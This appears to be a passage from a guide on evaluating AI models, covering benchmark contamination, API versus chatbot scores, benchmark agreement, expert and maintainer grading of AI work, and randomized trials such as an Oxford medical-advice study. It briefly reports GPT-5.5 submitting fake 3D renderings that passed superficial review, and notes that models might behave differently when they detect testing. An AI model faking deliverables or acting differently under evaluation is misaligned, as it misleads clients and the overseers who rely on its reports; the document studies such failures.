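Contamination means that a model's training data contained test items or close copies of them. It can raise a score without making the model better at new items. Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They suspect it in GSM8K because models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions. They advise benchmark authors to keep some items secret and include a "canary string", a unique piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it.

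Developers can also search for overlap themselves. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The researchers looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and paraphrased tasks. A search for identical passages alone would have missed the paraphrases. Their check covers only the tasks in this training set, not the much larger body of text used in pretraining.

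Even when no test items have leaked, some models will have had more practice at the kind of question in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect of this by comparing 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, trained before and after November 2023. That is about when developers began to report practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. With the same amount of pretraining computation, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

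The researchers then trained every model on the same data before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, and this remaining difference was not statistically significant.

To check that fine-tuning on the same material could produce such a lead, they fine-tuned some of the older models on it. These scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than older models without the fine-tuning, and the lead disappeared once both groups had been fine-tuned.

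Another experiment helps to separate the effect of practice from that of memorised questions. ARC tests school science and HellaSwag tests common sense. Both normally score a model on which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Under this scoring, newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark. When the researchers used MMLU's format, in which the model chooses from a list of options, the newer models were well ahead on the same questions. Memorised questions should have helped to some extent in both formats, so most of the lead probably came from practice at multiple choice.

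The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems compares this to choosing between a better student who didn't prepare for an exam and a worse one who did. The right choice depends on whether the model will be trained further. A company that will train it on its own data should want the better student. A hospital that will use it without further training needs whichever model writes better discharge letters now, so practice at writing them would be a real advantage, while practice at multiple choice would mostly be a distraction.

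Unequal practice also helps to explain why benchmarks rank models differently. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning them on that benchmark's training data. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put an average of 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after it.

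Before the practice, even two mathematics benchmarks agreed only slightly more than average, with a τ of 0.55. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses a method that needs no training data and reports a similar improvement for the same kind of comparison.

All 61 models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that lead the field in late 2026. Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models as they are is still useful for judging whether they are ready to deploy. Their method shows which model has the most potential for further training.

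### The same model in a different setting

Researchers usually run benchmarks through an API, the interface that developers' programs use to send requests to a model. Most people instead use a chatbot, to which the provider may add hidden instructions, search tools, filters or information about the user. Context validity is the degree to which a result from one of these settings holds in the other.

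In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and to the matching models on the API. They collected the data from March to May 2026. For the six benchmarks of general abilities, they used 858 informative items selected from the full 28,659. Three other benchmarks tested social bias, reliability of knowledge, and sycophancy, here meaning a model's tendency to side with whoever is telling the story.

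To make the two conditions comparable, the researchers asked each question five times, always in a new chat and a fresh browser session. They turned off memory, other personalisation, web search and other tools. Gemini's web search couldn't be turned off, so they instructed it not to search. They submitted each question to all the systems within seconds, in case a provider updated a model during the study. They scored both sets of answers in the same way, and a manual check of 1,280 items agreed with the automatic scoring 98.7% of the time.

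Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chatbots. All seven systems did worse as chatbots, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). The chatbots were also less consistent. Two attempts at the same question gave the same result, right or wrong, 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

The gaps on some benchmarks were much larger than these averages. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower as a chatbot than through the API on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse as a chatbot on the sycophancy test. Sometimes the chatbot did better. Switching from the API to the chatbot also changed the ranking of two models on WinoGrande. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but the Haiku chatbot scored slightly higher than the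 Sonnet chatbot, by 89.0% to 88.3%.

The rankings of the seven systems in the two settings had an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The rankings matched more closely when the systems' scores were further apart. The correlation was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored about 92% to 96%, but 0.96 on the knowledge benchmark, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%.

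Wang and colleagues could not find the cause of the accuracy gap between the chatbots and the API models. They gave the API models approximate versions of the chatbots' hidden instructions, which had circulated publicly. This made the API models less consistent, much like the chatbots, but the typical accuracy gap, ignoring its direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the amount of randomness or reasoning did not reliably remove the gap either. The providers may serve slightly different models in the two settings, which outsiders cannot check. The study covers only one subscription level per provider, and its benchmark questions are unlike ordinary conversations.

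A hospital that builds a letter-writing tool would probably use the API, so the published scores might come from the same interface. But the tool would also add instructions, select parts of the patient's record and perhaps truncate long documents. Any of these could affect the output as much as the hidden parts of a chatbot do, and only a test of the finished tool would include them.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the format of the prompt, the answer options and the system's instructions affected benchmark scores. A model might also behave differently if it detected that it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how it behaves in use.

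### How far benchmarks agree with one another

Despite these problems, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the rankings from a set of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as well as benchmarks from the same field. Such agreement would be very surprising if scores were mostly noise or reflected only the peculiarities of each benchmark.

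*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses this regularity to put models on a single scale even if they never took the same tests. Each model m gets one capability number C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope a. In simplified form, the expected score is

score ≈ σ(aᵦ · (Cₘ − Dᵦ)),

where σ is the S-shaped function used earlier for the mixture of two models. A model far below a benchmark's difficulty scores close to 0%, or whatever guessing would achieve, and one far above it scores close to 100%. Epoch AI fits these numbers to the results of about 200 models on about 40 benchmarks, and publishes the capability numbers as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, although this is partly because it is calculated from them.

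A single number does not capture all the differences between models' benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one factor accounts for about half of the variance in scores. A second, much weaker factor distinguishes models that are good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The title refers to this second factor, on which the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

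Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found an even simpler structure in a newer collection of scores from 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the possible scores were public, but in blocks with no missing scores, two factors explained over 90% of the variation. Five benchmarks were enough to predict a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 percentage points. For 27 newly released models, the median error was 4.83 points when predictions used only older data and five known scores per model. The researchers warn that a predictable benchmark can still be worth running because it may show where a model fails.

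Benchmark scores can also predict people's preferences. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite MixEval, a compact benchmark from 2024 whose rankings correlate at 0.96 with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. MixEval matches its items to real web queries, so a cheap automatic test with carefully selected questions may be a good substitute for thousands of votes. But the votes only show which answer people liked when they read it, not whether it later served its purpose.

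Benchmarks agree partly because the models being compared are very unequal. Epoch AI notes that the scores on one benchmark cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Choosing between the current leading models requires a much harder comparison.

The mix of questions in a benchmark can determine how models compare. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly assembled tests of 1,000 items from a large pool, varying the mix of subjects. The overall ranking of models could stay much the same, but some pairs swapped places, and the model a user would have selected changed.

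Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. Models may have one deep ability that improves their performance on everything, or developers may work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in both cases. But if models have one deep ability, a better model should also write better discharge letters even if nobody trained it to, whereas if developers improve abilities separately, it may not unless they worked on something similar.

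The experiment with equal practice offers some support for a common ability, because after practice a single factor accounted for 86% of the variance in Zhang and colleagues' scores. But their models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so much of that factor may be size. The "Claudiness" factor instead suggests that scores depend on developers' priorities, since it seems to reflect Anthropic's decision to concentrate on coding agents. Both explanations are probably partly right, which makes general scores most useful for tasks similar to those developers already train for.

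### Which model is better, how good it is, and whether it is good enough

Agreement between benchmarks can help a hospital choose between models for writing discharge letters. It is less help in judging how good the better model is or whether it is good enough to use. If one model is far ahead on many different benchmarks, it will probably write better letters too, so the hospital would be sensible to try it first. If two models are within a few points of each other, chance, the selection of questions or the interface could reverse their order, so the hospital should test both.

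Correlations between benchmarks cannot show how well a model performs. Subtracting 20 points from every model's score would leave the rankings unchanged, so two benchmarks can rank models identically even if one greatly overstates every model's performance. To estimate the level of performance, an evaluator needs sound test items, a scoring rule that produces few false passes, and test conditions close to those in which the model will be used. Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro left a single score uncertain between 71% and 100%, even though the benchmark's tasks came from real projects.

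Whether a model is good enough also depends on how much harm its errors do and what would happen without it. In the Dutch hospital study, a small share of the AI summaries were seriously incomplete. That might be acceptable in a hospital where a doctor compares every draft with the record, especially if many patients would otherwise leave without a letter, but it would be much harder to accept in one that sent the letters unread. Both hospitals could be using the same model with the same benchmark scores, so each has to decide how many incomplete letters it can tolerate and then count them in its own drafts.

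## Expert grading of finished work

Automated tests and expert readers sometimes disagree about the same work, and the simplest way to learn how often is to have both score it. Software is convenient for this because large projects already use both automated tests and maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into the code. A programmer proposes a change by submitting a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it into the project or asks for more work. Programming benchmarks usually count a change as correct if it passes the tests, but someone who uses a coding agent on such a project needs the change to get merged.

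### Passing the tests and getting merged

For METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, researchers gave 18 real software issues to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Fifteen issues came from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, large open-source projects with high standards. The projects' own developers had spent 20 minutes to four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent could not see the tests those developers had written for their solutions, and its code passed all of them 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

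The researchers then read 15 randomly chosen submissions and judged that the project could not merge any of them without substantial extra work.

| Fault | Share of the 11 submissions that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Key documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
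| Errors in formatting, style checks or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality, such as brittle or long-winded code | 64% | 50% |

One of the four submissions that passed the tests had an error in its core function, which the tests were meant to catch. The other faults were outside what the tests covered. For example, a test that compares a function's output with the right answer can't detect missing documentation. Every submission had at least three of the five faults. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole job.

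Four submissions is a very small sample, though. If maintainers could merge 40% of the agent's test-passing work, a random sample of four would still contain nothing mergeable about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The reviewers were also METR staff rather than the projects' maintainers, they knew that an AI had written the code, and their repair times were rough guesses. The study is therefore good evidence that tests miss much of what these projects require, but poor evidence of how much of the agent's work the maintainers would have rejected.

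A larger study by METR, from March 2026, gives a better estimate. Four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. Five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the code to resolve issues from SWE-bench Verified, an older programming benchmark. Of the 296 pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would but to ignore missing tests, since the agents hadn't been asked to write any. In the August study, missing tests had counted against all four submissions that passed.

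On average, the share of attempts that the maintainers would merge was 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Part of that gap is not specific to AI, because maintainers also reject good human work.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

To find out how often, METR mixed in 47 pull requests that people had written and the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. This is a human baseline, the score that work by competent people receives from the same graders under the same rules, and the researchers divided the models' scores by it:

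adjusted merge rate = raw merge rate / 0.68.

A model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because the human solutions all pass. The adjustment reduces the average gap from 34.9 points to 24.2, with a standard error of 2.7. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment.

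Dividing by 0.68 is correct if maintainers accept 68% of the changes that deserve merging and none of the others. Let q be the share of a model's changes that deserve merging, and f the chance that a maintainer accepts one that doesn't. Then

raw merge rate = 0.68 · q + f · (1 − q).

With f = 0, a raw rate of 34% gives q = 50%, as above. If maintainers accept one bad change in ten, the same 34% gives q = 41%, so in that respect the adjustment favors the models. It is also imprecise, because 47 pull requests are too few to estimate the baseline closely. The usual 95% range for the baseline is about 55% to 81%, so a raw score of 34% could mean an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%. The study's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

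The maintainers' fussiness about details doesn't fully explain the gap between the models' test scores and their adjusted scores. The maintainers rated the human pull requests as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, which suggests that they often rejected those over small points. But when the researchers counted a change as a success if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way there, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

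The same correction would be useful for discharge letters. The clinicians in the Dutch hospital study did not trust all of the doctors' summaries either, and dividing the AI's score by the doctors' score raises it from 85.3% to about 89%.

### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the change did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it ignored the project's conventions. These reasons distinguish models with similar test results. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on similar numbers of the 95 issues in the sample (61, 60 and 63 of their changes went to the maintainers as passes), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

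Progress between models can also look different to maintainers. Maintainers accepted few more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. This looks like a large gain on the benchmark, though a maintainer would still have sent most of those changes back, with an easier list of things to fix.

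The tests rarely rejected valid solutions. The maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found this error on only one issue. Overly strict tests, a common fault in SWE-Bench Pro, therefore don't seem to have distorted this comparison much.

Because developers train models heavily on tasks that programs can check, the theory suggests that the gap between test scores and merge rates should grow. The study provides only weak evidence of this. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is essentially no evidence. In scikit-learn, the gap seemed to shrink.

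Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the human authors could revise their changes before the projects merged them, so the result also doesn't show that models can't write mergeable code. The study counts a rejected change as a failure even if any competent programmer, or quite possibly the model, could fix the maintainer's objection in minutes. METR thinks better prompting would probably remove many of the problems, and notes that models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 might do better. The result suggests that a test score overstates how much of an agent's first attempt is usable as it stands.

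### Comparing a model's work with a professional's

Most office work doesn't come with a test suite, so evaluators rely on experts alone. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, compared models with professionals in 44 occupations. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output and, in each, chose the occupations with the highest total earnings among those done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished deliverable such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file.

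Experts graded work on 220 of these tasks, which OpenAI has made public. For each comparison, an expert from the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. The researchers sampled each model three times per task and had three experts grade each sample, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average.

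At launch, graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%, and that of GPT-4o, released in 2024, was 12.5%. Developers have released much stronger models since, so these percentages are mainly useful as a record of 2025. Models can also win for different reasons. Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on calculations and following instructions, so an accountant and an event planner might reasonably choose different models.

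The comparisons were not perfectly blind. The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the style, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. An expert's low or high opinion of AI could have affected the ranking.

A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses were. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other experts to regrade a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost. About 29% of these experts' ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong work, such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's work. Most of the rest was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If the sample was typical, about 18% of all GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use and about 2% were dangerous, figures that would matter more to many employers than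 the 39%.

Experts often disagree about which of two deliverables is better. The researchers scored each verdict 1 for the model, 0 for the professional and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement between two graders as one minus the difference between their scores. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin tosses. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but less often on work by capable OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own answers. The researchers still recommend using human experts.

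Results also depended on how much guidance the request included. Graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified, and the requests included where to look and what to produce. When the researchers cut the requests to an average of 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse. Office employees often have to work out such details themselves.

A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files as images before submitting them also helped. It removed the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs and, together with other changes to the setup, raised the win rate by about five points. Adding a paragraph of instructions could therefore fix some of the faults the experts had marked down.

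### Asking whether a client would accept the work

The Remote Labor Index judges work by the more commercial standard of whether a reasonable client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the index in October 2025. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, it consists of 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers on the platform Upwork, in 23 fields including 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The projects were worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each.

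An agent receives the client's brief and input files and has to produce everything the client ordered. Human graders compare the result with a professional freelancer's version of the same project. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which the graders judge its work acceptable to a paying client, even if it isn't better than the freelancer's.

| System | Reported | Automation rate |
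|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | before July 2026 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |

The best success rate rose more than sixfold in about eight months, as the number of successful projects went from 6 to 35. Fable 5, which had the 35 successes, attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would still have been 14.6%.

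The rise comes partly from better models and partly from how they were run. In the July round, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for correction until it accepted it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety thinks this feedback helped models turn larger budgets into better work. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other models up to $50, because Fable 5's tokens cost more. The scores don't show how much each of these factors contributed, but they are consistent with METR's suspicion that a single attempt without feedback understates what models can achieve.

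The center also tried to save money by having AI grade the projects. 新智元 reports that AI graders calibrated on older models ranked the models roughly correctly but overrated Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5 and GPT-5.5 by nearly 3. In one case GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings of a 3D object, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D model in suitable software and inspecting its shape. A person who looked only at the pictures would have missed it too. Manual assessment catches such false passes when graders use the work as a client would.

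### Why the two give such different pictures

In October 2025 the best published scores were 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Work that is usable but weaker than the professional's loses on GDPval but passes on the Remote Labor Index, so the difference in scoring rules should have made the Remote Labor Index score the higher of the two. If all of GPT-5's wins on GDPval were usable, along with the losses that the second group of experts did not call bad or catastrophic, about 82% of its deliverables were usable. That estimate is probably too high, since a deliverable can win just because the professional's was poor. Even so, the scoring rules can't explain a drop from 82% to a few percent.

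Most of the difference must come from the work itself. GDPval leaves out tasks that need proprietary software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. It covers many occupations whose product is a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The freelance projects often require specialised design, sound or video software, and together span 72 file types. They took people a median of 11.5 hours, compared with 5 hours for GDPval's public tasks.

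A project with many parts also gives an agent more chances to fail. Suppose it gets each part right 95% of the time, independently, and the client will reject the whole delivery if any part is wrong. It would then succeed on 77% of jobs with 5 parts and 13% of jobs with 40. In a comparison with a professional, both versions may have mistakes, and the grader only has to say which is better. The hours a task takes can't be the whole explanation, however. GPT-5 and its rivals won less often on GDPval's longer tasks, but 新智元 reports that on the Remote Labor Index, the time a person needs is not a good guide to how hard a project is for AI.

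Each percentage describes one collection of tasks under one rule, not how much human work AI can do, so an evaluator should look for the collection closest to the intended use. Writing a discharge letter from a patient's record is much more like GDPval's document work than like animating a video. A low automation rate therefore needn't deter a hospital that wants help with such letters, but an architecture firm that wants finished 3D models should take it seriously.

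### Grading against an employer's own standard

An organisation can also test models on its own work instead of using the general collections. In October 2026, Epoch AI's staff gave six models 11 tasks of the kind the staff do themselves, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the rubric's points on average. The graders applied the standards they expect of human work.

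A score of 65% could mean that the models finished about two thirds of the tasks perfectly or that they did about two thirds of every task, and an employer would find the first result much more useful. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a second round with six models. None of them met the standard for an employee, including the two named in the title, which were then at the top of Epoch AI's own index of benchmark scores.

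These results are among the most recent from studies that use human standards, and they suggest that the gap between benchmark scores and the quality of finished work persisted into late 2026. The test is small, though, and others may not share a research organisation's idea of a good article. It is mainly useful to others as an example. A hospital could choose 11 recurring writing tasks, decide in advance what it would accept from a new doctor, and grade a model's drafts by that standard.

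### Tasks with no answer key

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. Its 38% pass rate on the 18 issues, which took people 1.3 hours on average, fits that figure reasonably well. However, none of the submissions reviewed was ready to merge, so the time horizon reflected the length of checkable programming tasks the model could complete, not the length of tasks a project could give it without any follow-up work.

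In METR's original chart, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the chart in November with tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

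In one of the tasks that call for judgement, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another of these tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The contrast with coding fits the idea that training helps most where a program can check the answer, but it is weaker evidence than the study with the maintainers, because nobody scored the same work in two ways. Designing a useful evaluation may simply be harder than a long programming task. The zero is also hard to interpret without a human baseline, because METR's staff design evaluations professionally and might reject most proposals from capable outsiders too. The result would be strong evidence about the models if the staff would accept half of those outside proposals, but weak evidence if they would accept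 one in twenty.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He also thinks a fuller understanding will need much more work. For now, anyone told that a model has a long time horizon should ask whether the tasks they have in mind have answers a program could check.

### From grades to hours saved

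Employers usually want to know whether a model will save time or money, and grades of finished work can supply a first estimate. Patwardhan and colleagues imagine a professional who lets the model try, reviews the result and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time per task is

M + R + (1 − w) · H,

where M is the time the model takes, R the time to review its work, w the model's win rate and H the time a person needs to do the task. On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R 109 minutes. GPT-5 took only about 4 or 5 minutes per task, and its win rate was 39%, so the total is about 360 minutes. This makes the professional about 1.12 times as fast as without the model. With GPT-4o the speed falls to 0.87 times the original, because the professional spends nearly two hours reviewing work that usually turns out to be inadequate.

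The model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) / H, or about 28% with these figures. Nearly all of the time in M + R is review, so the threshold would fall a lot if an expert could check the work in half an hour, but would barely change if the model answered instantly.

The real saving might be larger than the formula suggests, because a professional could repair a nearly good deliverable instead of starting again, and could use work that was acceptable but not a winner. But the formula also assumes that the reviewer always recognises bad work, and it leaves out the harm done by a catastrophic mistake that gets through. The harm from a discharge letter with the wrong dose could outweigh the minutes saved on hundreds of other letters.

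In the August study, METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair one of the agent's submissions, including those that failed the tests, compared with 1.3 hours to write the code from scratch. This suggests a saving of about 36 minutes per issue, before review. Yet in METR's trial of developer speed, which supplied the issues, experienced developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The two results are compatible because the developers in the trial were not repairing this agent's finished submissions. But someone who had only graded the code would not have predicted the slowdown, because graders don't see the time people spend explaining a task to a model, waiting for it and deciding whether to trust the answer.

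## Controlled experiments with people using AI

Someone who grades a finished piece of work can't see how its author would have done without AI. Suppose doctors who use a drafting tool write discharge letters that score 14 out of 15. If the same doctors would have scored 10 by hand, the tool has improved their letters a great deal. If they would have scored 14 anyway, it hasn't improved them at all. Researchers often call this difference uplift:

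uplift = E[Y with the system] − E[Y without it].

Y is the outcome of interest, such as a letter's score, and E is the average over people or tasks. A doctor can't write the same letter for the first time twice, so nobody can observe the result both with and without the system in a single case. Experimenters therefore choose at random who may use the system. Skill, motivation and case difficulty then tend to balance between the groups, and a difference too large to be luck can be attributed to the system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word suggests improvement, and the difference can be zero or negative.

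Unlike controlled experiments with users, most benchmarks score the model on its own. People working with the model may do worse than it does alone if they leave out information it needs, or better if they correct its mistakes.

### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a University of Oxford trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, measured all three quantities. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten short descriptions of a medical problem and imagined having it. They then chose a service, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that informed their choice.

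The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups could each consult one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. A program checked the conditions participants named against this list, allowing for misspellings, and made four mistakes in 200 answers that the researchers also scored by hand.

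| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's side of a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants with models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which puts its success rate at up to about 48%. The models alone chose the right service 56.3% of the time on average, while participants did so about 43% of the time with or without a model. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The models therefore did not detectably improve participants' choice of service and made them worse at naming conditions, although each model alone had done better than the people it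 assisted.

The scoring rule may exaggerate the fall in the table. It counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of service doesn't have this problem because everyone picks exactly one. The fall there was smaller, from 56.3% to about 43%, but this choice determines what care a patient gets.

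In the transcripts, information was lost both from participant to model and from model to participant. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out something important, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words, though only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

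Participants also did little better than chance at picking correct conditions from the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's experience and the well-described case a benchmark starts with the "preformulation gap". The Oxford trial covers only part of this gap, because participants had the symptoms in writing. Real patients first have to notice their symptoms, so they might leave out even more. But a person in real pain also has a stronger reason to describe it carefully than someone earning £2.25 for a study. Studies of clinics that use AI with real patients can account for such differences.

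### Whether cheaper tests predicted the result

Bean, Payne and colleagues also tried two substitutes for human participants. One was a set of 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the participants using it got the corresponding scenario right.

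The other substitute was a simulated patient played by GPT-4o, which received the scenario and consulted one of the three models, ten times for each combination of scenario and model. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and chose the right service 57.3% of the time. Their choices of service were also unnaturally uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did.

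The simulation poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where the simulated patients' accuracy in choosing a service was 10 percentage points higher, the human participants' accuracy was only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and human accuracy. These estimates are imprecise because each is based on ten scenarios, but relying on the simulated patients' success rate alone would have misled anyone deciding whether to release the product.

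Simulators can improve by learning from real users. In *ChatBench* (2025), Chang, Anderson and Hofman turned 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU into conversations. In the main experiment, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and answers were scored against a key. Workers earned a fixed fee plus ten cents for each correct answer.

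The researchers then trained a simulated user on conversations about 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Training raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy across questions from 0.41 to 0.63 with GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 with Llama. Like the simulated patients in Oxford, the untrained simulator had rarely made the mistakes people make. But Llama's own accuracy when it was given the whole question and could answer freely had a correlation of 0.61 with its users' accuracy, so the simulator added little for that model.

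### Benchmark questions in conversation

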